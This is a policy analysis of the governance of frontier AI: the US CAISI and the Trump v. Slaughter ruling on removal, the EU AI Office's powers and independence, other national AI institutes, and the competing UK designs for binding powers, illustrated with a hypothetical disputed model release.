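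Obernolte's larger proposal, drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make CAISI permanent and require large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing risk and pay a licensed private auditor to check that they followed them. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would give the centre power over auditors and some indirect influence over developers, who could not choose a firm that CAISI had refused to license.

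The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director under this draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Enacting it would therefore make the centre harder to abolish but no more independent of the Secretary. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles for AI regulation in October that also give the federal government a testing role. Congress could still create a separate regulator, but the Supreme Court has now limited how independent that regulator could be.

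### The president's power to dismiss

For most of the past century, Congress put certain regulators outside the ordinary departments. A commission usually ran each one, and the president could dismiss a commissioner only for a cause listed in the law. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The Court considered the FTC's work at the time partly judicial and partly legislative, and so not part of the president's executive power.

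In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. Members of at least eight independent agencies brought similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

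Slaughter lost by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts identified three of the FTC's powers as executive:

- making detailed rules that have the force of law
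- investigating companies and deciding cases against them in its own proceedings
- suing companies for penalties and other remedies

A regulator of frontier AI would need at least one of these powers, and probably all three. Congress could still give the regulator its own staff, budget and expert procedures, and require the Senate to confirm its leaders. But the president could dismiss those leaders for enforcing the law against a company the White House wanted to help. The developer in the previous section's example would have to consider that possibility when deciding whether to pay for safety work.

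The ruling does not settle the position of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, or of certain specialist courts. It also leaves a possible exception for offices that have no executive power, and Roberts cited an earlier distinction between the power to sue companies and powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect the head of a body that only tests models and publishes the results. This inference rests on a short passage that one justice in the majority, Clarence Thomas, declined to join. It would also be harder to defend if the testing body licensed auditors, as Obernolte and Trahan propose.

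On the same day, the Court ruled narrowly against Trump over his attempt to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, because his administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). At least one powerful US regulator therefore still has some protection, but its defenders rely on a history going back to the national banks of the 1790s and 1810s, and a new AI agency would have no such history.

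### The American argument about accountability

Roberts's reasoning closely resembles the British case for putting a minister in charge. When an official uses power badly, he wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that independent agencies are never free of politics. In his view, if the president cannot control them, congressional committees gain more influence over them and voters find it harder to see who was responsible.

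This reasoning assumes that the power to dismiss officials is enough to make them accountable. Bovens's definition also requires officials to explain their conduct, and Slaughter and Bedoya were dismissed without first having to do so. The president's accountability to voters is also weaker than Roberts implies, because a second-term president cannot stand again.

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling a "half-baked theory of executive power" and predicted chaos, according to the ABA Journal. She expected it to disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to rely on technical expertise, such as those that regulate broadcasting and financial markets. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, was struck by how broad the majority's language was.

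Trump was at least more open about removing the FTC's commissioners than British ministers were about Marcus Bokkerink. He told the commissioners in writing that he was dismissing them over policy, so critics knew what to attack and a court could rule on his reason. Bokkerink resigned before anyone could test his legal protection. The FTC's commissioners refused to resign, so the president had to dismiss them, and they then lost their legal protection in court.

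The ruling concerns federal officials, so a state could still try to protect the head of its own AI regulator. New York did not do so in its frontier AI law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The law provides for an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override many state AI laws for three years.

### Who decides for the EU AI Office?

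The EU's counterpart to the US centre, the AI Office, has binding powers that the centre lacks. The office is a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission created it by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it in the directorate-general for digital policy (DG CONNECT).

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, followed that summer. It defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and gives the Commission itself the powers over general-purpose models. People can use these models for many different tasks, and they include the frontier models that AISI tests. Officials in the AI Office do the work, but they have no legal identity of their own, like officials in a British department.

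The Commission can demand documents from a developer, examine a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and hear the reply.

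The 27 Commissioners, one from each member state, take the Commission's decisions collectively, though they can delegate routine ones to a single Commissioner. Henna Virkkunen is the Commissioner for digital policy. National governments nominate the Commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them as a group. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. The Commission is therefore more independent of the French or German government than a French or German ministry could be, but its members are still politicians with many other aims.

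The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists that can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model the panel considers dangerous. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it could not later claim that it hadn't been warned. AISI's directors have no equivalent right.

### How Parliament and the courts check it

Members of the European Parliament can question Commissioners and officials, set up inquiries and vote on the Commission's budget. Their strongest sanction is a motion of censure, which forces the entire Commission to resign if it passes with two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. In July 2025 a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed by 360 votes to 175. Parliament cannot dismiss Virkkunen alone, and its members are very unlikely to remove all 27 Commissioners over one unit's mishandling of an AI model.

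The courts are a more practical check. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision because the Commission exceeded its powers, followed an unfair procedure or broke EU law. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can also change the amount of a fine, and may raise it. A company that challenges an order normally has to obey it while the case is pending unless a judge suspends it, whereas Clearview could wait for its British appeals to finish before paying its fine.

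EU cases can take even longer than Clearview's. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market power. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in October 2024, more than 15 years after the original decision. The Commission can enforce an urgent order against an AI developer during such a case, but both sides could wait many years to learn whether the order was lawful.

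### Objections to an enforcer inside the Commission

In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed a different kind of AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality. It would mainly have coordinated national regulators, because Parliament had not yet agreed to central enforcement against model developers. The office created by the final law is less independent, although its work has much greater consequences.

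A Commissioner who wants a trade deal or an investment has a reason to be lenient with a company, just as a national minister does. Critics of the Commission raised this problem long before the AI Act. In 2015 Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister, suggested moving competition enforcement out of the Commission as it became more political.

A case involving Google suggests that this concern is justified but easy to exaggerate. In early September 2025 the Commission held back a fine over Google's advertising technology. News agencies reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, was worried about tariff negotiations with the United States. Within days the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine anyway, and Trump threatened to retaliate. A colleague with other priorities could delay the decision but did not stop it. The outcome might differ for an AI model whose dangers are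 harder to prove than a company's past market conduct.

The AI Office also helps promote European AI by funding research and supporting companies that want to use the technology. It therefore faces the same conflict as CAISI, and it has the power to be too lenient with European developers or too strict with their American competitors.

Defenders of the arrangement can cite EU law as well as the Commission's record against large companies. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice limited the discretionary powers that could be transferred to separate bodies, and EU lawyers long took this to mean that agencies could not make major policy choices. But the court relaxed this limit in 2014, when it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban certain trades in an emergency. In 2024 the EU created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority that will supervise some financial firms directly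 and can fine them. The EU could probably have given an AI agency closely defined powers too.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that time the AI Office worked informally with companies that had signed its code of practice, a voluntary document setting out ways to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

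The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission appears not to have fined any developer by early December. Four months is too short to judge the office by its fines, since officials have to gather evidence and give a developer time to answer. A better early test would be whether the Commission demands documents from a company that refuses to cooperate, and whether it makes those demands public.

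In November 2025 the Commission also proposed that the AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervise AI products built by the same company that made the underlying model. This would spare companies from dealing with many regulators, but it would take cases away from bodies that are legally required to be independent.

### The independence required of national authorities

Each EU country must name market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market. The AI Act requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them enough money and skilled staff. It contains no similar clause on the AI Office's independence from the Commission, although the office oversees the most powerful developers.

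For especially sensitive uses, such as policing, migration and the courts, the Act requires governments to assign oversight to their data protection authorities or to bodies with equivalent safeguards. These bodies have much stronger protection from political influence. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU law by letting its states supervise the data protection authorities that oversaw private companies. The court held that even the risk of political influence could affect the authorities' decisions.

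The AI Act's general duty to act independently leaves governments more freedom. Italy gave the task of supervising AI products to its cybersecurity agency, which answers to the Prime Minister. Germany's government proposed using its existing network regulator, with a separate independent chamber for sensitive uses. In 2023, Spain created AESIA, the first agency in the EU devoted to supervising AI. AESIA has its own legal personality, but its president is also the secretary of state for AI in the digital ministry. A politician can therefore lead an authority that must act independently, and a court would have to decide what "independently" means if a company challenged the authority's decisions.

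### Seven other national institutes

The table shows how seven governments set up their AI institutes. The institutes are all evaluators or research organisations without binding powers, though some of their host ministries also regulate.

| Country | Host body | Legal form | Powers over developers | Who appoints the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit in a public agency under the economy ministry | None | The agency, whose own head the minister appoints |
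| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Centre in a state-funded research institute | None | The research institute |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | University research centre | None | The university |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Office in a department | None | The department |
| France | General secretariat for defence and national security, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Network of existing public bodies, with no legal personality | None | The two bodies steer it jointly, with no separate statutory head |
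| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Network of universities and research institutes | None | The ministry, through the mission |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Office in a department | None | The department |

Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest found much the same in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which compared the early institutes of the UK, the United States and Japan. These were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers. They did research, helped to develop standards and worked with one another. One likely reason governments chose this form is speed, since they don't need to pass a law to set up a body that evaluates AI systems.

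The institutes differ most in who employs the scientists. Canada and Australia put their institutes inside a government department. Singapore relies on a university, where a minister cannot give professors orders as he or she could civil servants. That gives unwelcome findings some protection, but the government funds the centre and could stop. A university team may also find it harder to get secret intelligence. France did almost the opposite. Its national security secretariat, which works for the Prime Minister, steers a group of established laboratories and agencies.

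South Korea has gone furthest in putting its arrangements into law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives its safety institute a legal basis, which CAISI and AISI lack. The Act also lets the science minister investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about £15,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. The regulator is therefore inside a ministry that also promotes the Korean AI industry, while the safety institute, which carries out evaluations, is part of a research institute.

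China has some of the strongest pre-release controls on AI. Companies offering generative AI to the public must generally pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency's officials can stop a product from reaching users. They work under the Communist Party's leadership and have no independence from political leaders.

### Has anyone created a fully independent AI regulator?

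No government appears to have created a frontier AI regulator with both binding powers and full legal protection from politicians. The EU has binding powers, but its executive holds them. Spain has a dedicated agency, led by a member of the government's administration. The United States can no longer protect the head of such a regulator from the president unless the Supreme Court makes an exception.

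Independent regulators created for other purposes have come closest. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. No minister made the decision, and Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and more control over their data.

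That authority could act quickly because it already had legal powers, expert staff and protection from ministers. But its law covered personal data, so it could examine whether OpenAI had a right to train on Italians' information, but not whether the model could help someone build a weapon. An equally independent body would need new powers and access to secret material to judge the weapons risk, and the government would have to accept that it might block a model ministers wanted to use.

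## Who should hold binding powers over AI developers in the UK?

No public body in the UK has a general power to make an AI developer hand over an unreleased model for testing, or to delay a release because the model is dangerous. Many MPs, peers and campaigners want to change that, but they disagree about who should hold the power. Their proposals amount to four designs:

- Ministers hold the powers, and AISI advises them.
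- AISI becomes a regulator and holds the powers itself.
- AISI becomes an independent technical body, and a minister or regulator acts on its findings.
- A new regulator holds the powers, and AISI advises it.

Parliament could also divide the powers between two bodies. One would have powers of access, which let it demand documents and test models, and the other could delay, restrict or withdraw a model. In aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch has powers of access, but the Civil Aviation Authority decides whether an airline may fly.

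### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government has started with powers of access, using the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The Bill updates the rules for organisations that run essential services, such as electricity, water and hospitals, and for some of their technology suppliers. AI developers were not its main subject. When MPs debated new clauses on 16 June 2026, one proposal was to review foreign states' ownership of the bodies the Bill covers, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

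By early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said he would consider how the bill could better protect essential services, and announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

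The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

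A power to investigate incidents would help AISI only after something had gone wrong, whereas a general power to test could secure the early access that developers now give voluntarily. Ministers plan to consult industry and settle much of this later in secondary legislation, the detailed rules that a minister makes under an Act. Parliament can normally approve or reject such rules but cannot amend them.

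Peers had already objected to the freedom that another part of the bill gives ministers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed removing a minister's power to use regulations to change how the government consults on a code of practice and how Parliament scrutinises it. His amendment, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), followed a recommendation from the Lords committee that checks such powers.

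To safeguard companies' information, the October package limits international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could therefore pass information to the United States but not to Japan or South Korea, whose AI institutes work with AISI.

The existing cyber regulations let companies challenge enforcement notices and fines in the First-tier Tribunal, which applies the principles of judicial review. If ministers use the same route for AI, developers would not get a merits appeal.

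The bill had left the Commons before ministers proposed the clause, so MPs never examined the clause line by line in committee. They considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as going through Parliament.

The clause probably leaves large gaps even if Smith's broad interpretation is right. On 18 November, a month after ministers tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed access to models and the power to halt deployment among the powers the UK lacks.

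### Orders in an emergency

The bill would already give ministers one power to issue directions, in cases of national security. In August Baroness Lloyd, for the government, proposed describing these directions as available "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The directions are aimed at organisations the bill regulates, so a minister might be able to keep a dangerous model out of the electricity grid by directing the grid's operator, without any power over the developer.

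*Alex Sobel's amendment*, proposed by a Labour MP, went further. It would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system it runs, in "an AI security or operational emergency". The amendment would not have required them to make these regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have done nothing.

Peers were still asking for an emergency power in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the response that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A hospital that depends on an American model would lose the service if a minister shut the model down, so the power would be easier to use if the hospital had an alternative.

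Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has called for a new regulator. The two proposals are compatible, because a minister could issue emergency orders while a regulator made routine decisions about releases. There are good reasons to involve a minister in an emergency, which may leave only hours to act and affect hospitals, the police and foreign governments at once. Developers usually plan releases months ahead, so a regulator would have time to gather evidence and hear objections. This division depends on how broadly the law defines an emergency, because a minister who could call any worrying test result an emergency could act without the regulator.

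### Turning AISI into a regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about the risk of losing control of advanced AI, has proposed making AISI an independent regulator under the science department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Burnham has since abolished that department, but the proposal could work under another one.

AISI's expertise is the best argument for this design. Narayan told MPs in October that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. A second body would have to compete for the same few people, on public-sector pay, and might end up with inspectors who could not follow AISI's reports. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complains that AISI can currently advise a company to reduce a serious risk but can do nothing more if the company refuses.

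ControlAI also argues that the government had already promised to move AISI from an advisory role to a statutory one. This is only partly right, because Peter Kyle's 2024 plan would have made AISI an arm's-length body by law but might not have given it power to punish anyone.

The change could also make AISI a worse tester. Developers now give it early versions of their models and discuss weaknesses that the public has not seen. If the same staff could fine them, the developers' lawyers would have reason to vet every answer. Parliament could make disclosure compulsory, but a legal duty to answer questions would not make a company volunteer a problem that nobody has asked about.

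A regulator that has approved a model also has a reason to play down later evidence against it. Separate testers would be freer to report that the approval was a mistake. The MHRA manages this tension by consulting an outside expert committee before refusing a medicine, and an enlarged AISI could do the same before approving or blocking a model.

ControlAI wants the law to go further than release controls. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the UK, and would create powers to monitor and restrict work that leads towards it. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most subjects. The enforcer would have to decide which existing research came too close to superintelligence, perhaps years before anyone agreed that the research was dangerous. Parliament could support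 making AISI a regulator without accepting this ban, since ControlAI's two proposals are separate.

### An independent technical institute

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former Prime Minister, supports a narrower change, in which AISI would become an independent technical body but not a regulator. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* dates from when Kyle's department was still drafting its bill. The paper praises Britain's use of existing regulators as adaptable, but finds that many of them lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal with AI. It suggests that frontier models may need a more centralised approach.

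Independence would help most with publication, because the institute could report an embarrassing result without a minister's approval. Its scientists would also keep a working relationship with developers, who would have less to fear from the institute than from a regulator.

However, this design does not settle who would act on AISI's findings. If AISI reported that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, a minister or regulator would still have to decide what to do. Making AISI independent is therefore better seen as an addition to either design in which AISI advises than as an alternative.

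Independence from British ministers would not secure access either, as the dispute with the White House in September showed. Parliament could give a technical institute a right to demand models and leave penalties to a court, which is roughly how accident investigators work. That would keep the institute partly separate from enforcement, though companies might become less candid once they had to cooperate.

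### A new regulator for the whole supply chain

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations, including a new oversight body to cover every stage of AI, from design to everyday use. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, describes the proposal as a body "with teeth".

A company that buys an AI system to select job applicants usually cannot inspect how the developer trained it. Yet the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability to such customers. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, explains that the committee's recommendations would require developers, as well as their customers, to check for risks and deal with them, and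 would ban systems that infer people's emotions.

The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes, unfair profiling of prisoners, disciplinary action against workers and facial recognition in public places. These harms affect people now, and dealing with them goes well beyond what AISI does. A single body could pursue a case from the user of a system back to its developer.

Combining this work with frontier testing would have drawbacks. Specialists in discrimination and in cyber-attacks need different skills, and one major incident could draw money and attention away from other complaints. Everyday complaints could also crowd out testing, because a regulator receives thousands of complaints about everyday harms but none about a disaster it has prevented. Parliament would need to rank the body's duties or divide it into separate parts with their own budgets.

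Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a body with a similar breadth but weaker powers. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in November 2023, would create an AI Authority that is closer to a coordinator than to a body that licenses models. The Authority would look for gaps between existing regulators, coordinate their approach and accredit independent auditors, whom companies would have to let in.

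In a Lords debate on 4 June, a speaker again made the case for the bill's main elements, including a legal basis for its principles, a responsible AI officer in each business, and clear labelling (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which has called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

The AI Authority would have little protection from ministers, even though it would sit outside a department. Under Holmes's first draft of the bill, a minister would create the Authority by regulations and, after consulting, could use further regulations to change its functions or dissolve it.

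Any new regulator would take time to start work. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and its first main duties for companies took effect in March 2025, even though Ofcom already existed and had been preparing for years. Frontier developers released several generations of models over a similar period. Ministers could act sooner if they held the powers themselves, because AISI and the Cabinet Office already have staff.

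### How the business committee divides the decision

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out the most detailed list of missing powers in its November report. It has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members and had begun its inquiry only five weeks earlier, with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It identified ten gaps:

1. The UK has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds.
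2. Nobody has a statutory power of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls are insufficient on how companies train and contain models, or use them internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
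9. Victims lack adequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The committee's call for a power to halt deployment seems at first to conflict with its view that government must decide which risks society accepts, because a regulator that blocks a model has in effect decided that the risk was unacceptable. Requiring a minister to approve every order would keep that decision with government, but the regulator would then be only an adviser.

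The order of the list suggests a way to reconcile the two. Government would first close the first gap by making the political choice of which harms are unacceptable and where to set thresholds. It would answer to Parliament for that choice. Whoever held the power to stop would then apply the thresholds to particular models, using evidence from the other measures.

This division works only if the thresholds are fairly precise. A rule against "unreasonable risk" would leave almost all of the political decision to the regulator. A very exact rule, such as a maximum score on one test, could be obsolete within months, and developers could train their models to pass it. The committee accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology. But each time ministers revise a threshold, they can also relax it for a company they want to please.

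The committee does not expect one regulator to solve the whole problem and thinks five approaches may be needed together: rules against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. AISI would remain important under all of them. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and wants to protect its access to talent, but points out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

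### Ministers' replies

Ministers have mostly responded to such proposals by defending existing regulators and AISI's voluntary work, while keeping new laws under consideration. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even which risks they should address. Experts also still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs.

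*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. Cooperating with AISI becomes riskier for a developer the more MPs treat its findings as grounds for restricting a company.

Burnham moved closer to the business committee's position on 30 November, when he presented his four principles to MPs. He wanted independent checks on developers, humans to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, and developers to report incidents quickly. All three resemble items on the committee's list, as Byrne told him. Burnham said that AI companies had told him intervention was needed. He also disclosed that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

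But Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and did not announce a British regulator to enforce them. Byrne pressed him on whether companies would accept the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies. A power to demand such evidence would make the companies' attitude less important.

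Pressure on ministers continued on 4 December, when the chair of the technology committee asked for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026). The human rights committee asked in its report for a government reply within two months, by mid-November. The same two-month convention gives ministers until mid-January 2027 to answer the business committee.

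### A disputed release under two designs

A hypothetical case shows why it matters who holds the powers. AISI tests a new model and finds that it can break into simulated company networks with little human help. It estimates a 10% chance that criminals would use the model for attacks costing the UK £5 billion. The developer objects that the simulated networks had no security staff, and puts the chance at 1%. Delaying the model's release by two months would cost British users £200 million but give the developer time to add safeguards, which in this example would prevent the attacks.

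The expected cost of releasing the model now is the chance of the attacks multiplied by their cost:

- On AISI's estimate, it is 0.10 × £5 billion = £500 million, so delay is cheaper.
- On the developer's estimate, it is 0.01 × £5 billion = £50 million, so release is cheaper.

If a delay would cost £200 million and an attack would cost £5 billion, delaying and not delaying have the same expected cost when the chance of an attack is 4%. Whether the true chance is nearer 10% or 1% is a technical question. But using 4% as the limit involves a political judgement, because it treats a pound lost in an attack as no worse than a pound lost through delay. A government could reasonably be more cautious because the victims of an attack never agreed to take the risk, so it might require a delay whenever the chance is above 2%.

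Suppose first that ministers hold the powers to inspect and test, and that Parliament has also given them the power to stop releases. AISI sends its results to Narayan, who can also consult the National Cyber Security Centre, the developer and colleagues who want the company to invest in Britain. He decides to delay the release by two months. Unless the Act requires it, he does not have to say which estimate he accepted or what limit he applied.

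MPs can ask Narayan in the Commons that week why he acted, but he controls how much of AISI's evidence they see. The developer can ask a court to review the order. If the evidence is secret, the judge may hear some of it without the developer or its lawyers present, while a security-cleared advocate represents the developer's interests. The court will uphold the order if Narayan followed the law and had a rational basis for trusting AISI, even if the judge finds the developer's estimate more convincing.

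Under a separate regulator, ministers have already published the 2% limit and MPs have approved it. The regulator asks AISI for its results and lets the developer reply. It then commissions a further test on a network with active defenders. It concludes that the chance is about 5%, orders the delay and publishes its reasons without the dangerous details. Its chief executive explains the decision to a select committee, while Narayan answers for the 2% limit.

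Parliament has given the developer a merits appeal to a tribunal with technical members, but the order stays in force during the appeal. If the tribunal puts the chance at 1.5%, it can cancel the order, because that is below the limit. Under judicial review, a court would probably let the regulator's estimate of 5% stand if it was reasonable.

| Question | Ministers hold the powers | Separate regulator, advised by AISI |
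|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The AI minister, or officials in the minister's name | The regulator, within a limit that ministers set in advance |
| On whose evidence? | AISI's, with advice from other officials and the developer's reply | AISI's, the developer's and any tests the regulator commissions |
| Who explains it to Parliament? | The minister | The regulator for the decision, the minister for the limit |
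| Who can overturn it? | The same minister or a successor; a court, if the order was unlawful | The regulator; a tribunal, on the merits; Parliament, by changing the law |
| Who pays if it was too strict? | The developer and British users; the minister faces criticism from business | The developer and British users; the regulator's leaders face criticism |
| Who pays if it was too lax? | The victims, mainly; the minister may lose office | The victims, mainly; the regulator's head may lose the job, and the minister may have to defend the limit |

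The designs differ little in the last two rows. A court that finds a government order unlawful does not normally award damages for that reason alone, so the developer would usually bear its losses from a mistaken delay. Parliament has also protected some regulators, including the FCA, from most claims for damages. People harmed by a model that should have been delayed would struggle to recover money from anonymous criminals.

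Victims could sue the developer only if the law made it liable, which is the problem both committees raised. Better rules on liability would therefore do more to change who pays than moving the decision from a minister to a regulator. They could also change the developer's behaviour before a minister or regulator had to decide. A company that expected to pay for £5 billion of damage if it occurred would lose £50 million on average by releasing the model, even on its own estimate of a 1% risk. It would delay voluntarily if waiting cost less than that.

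The rest of the table depends on details that Parliament could change. It could require a minister to publish reasons, or allow a merits appeal against a minister's order. It could also let a minister overrule the regulator for national security, as long as the minister did so openly. But the minister would then have to explain to MPs both the exception and the original limit.

A minister could not legally direct the regulator in this example, but if AISI stayed in the Cabinet Office, the minister could still influence what AISI tested and how much of what it found reached the regulator. To guard against this, the regulator would need a right to see AISI's complete results and enough money to commission its own tests. Making AISI an independent technical body would offer further protection.

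Precise percentages are also unrealistic for an attack that has never happened, so a practical limit would probably describe what a model can do, for example whether it can take over a defended company network without expert help. The developer would then argue that AISI's test did not count because nobody was defending the network, and the regulator would have to decide what ministers had meant by "defended". Individual cases would therefore still require some political judgement, though much less than if the regulator had no limit to apply.

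### Developers outside Britain

Whichever body holds the powers, they will be limited because the leading developers are foreign companies. The business committee says most of the firms that make the most advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Parliament can write a law that applies to companies abroad, as Smith believes the October clause would, but enforcing it would be harder. The UK could fine a British subsidiary, bar a model from British customers or restrict data centres on its territory, but it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in California against the wishes of the company and the US government.

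In the hypothetical case, an order to delay the model would keep it from law-abiding British customers. Criminals could still use it from another country to attack British networks, and British security staff would have to wait for a tool that might help them find weaknesses before the criminals do. The order would prevent the attacks only if the developer delayed the release everywhere or other governments took similar action.

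A legal power of access might have helped AISI in September's dispute with the White House. The companies could have replied that British law required them to supply the models if they wanted to sell in the UK. They might also have delayed their UK releases, or asked the US government to put pressure on the British government. A minister could respond to that pressure by negotiating and offering something in return. A regulator with a fixed statutory duty would have less to offer, which would protect it from a bad deal but might prolong the dispute.

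Open models are harder still to control, and the committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more of them. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but no British order could retrieve copies of an open model from computers around the world. A UK power to stop the release of an open model would have to take effect before publication, and it would not bind a developer with no business in Britain. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants the UK to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.
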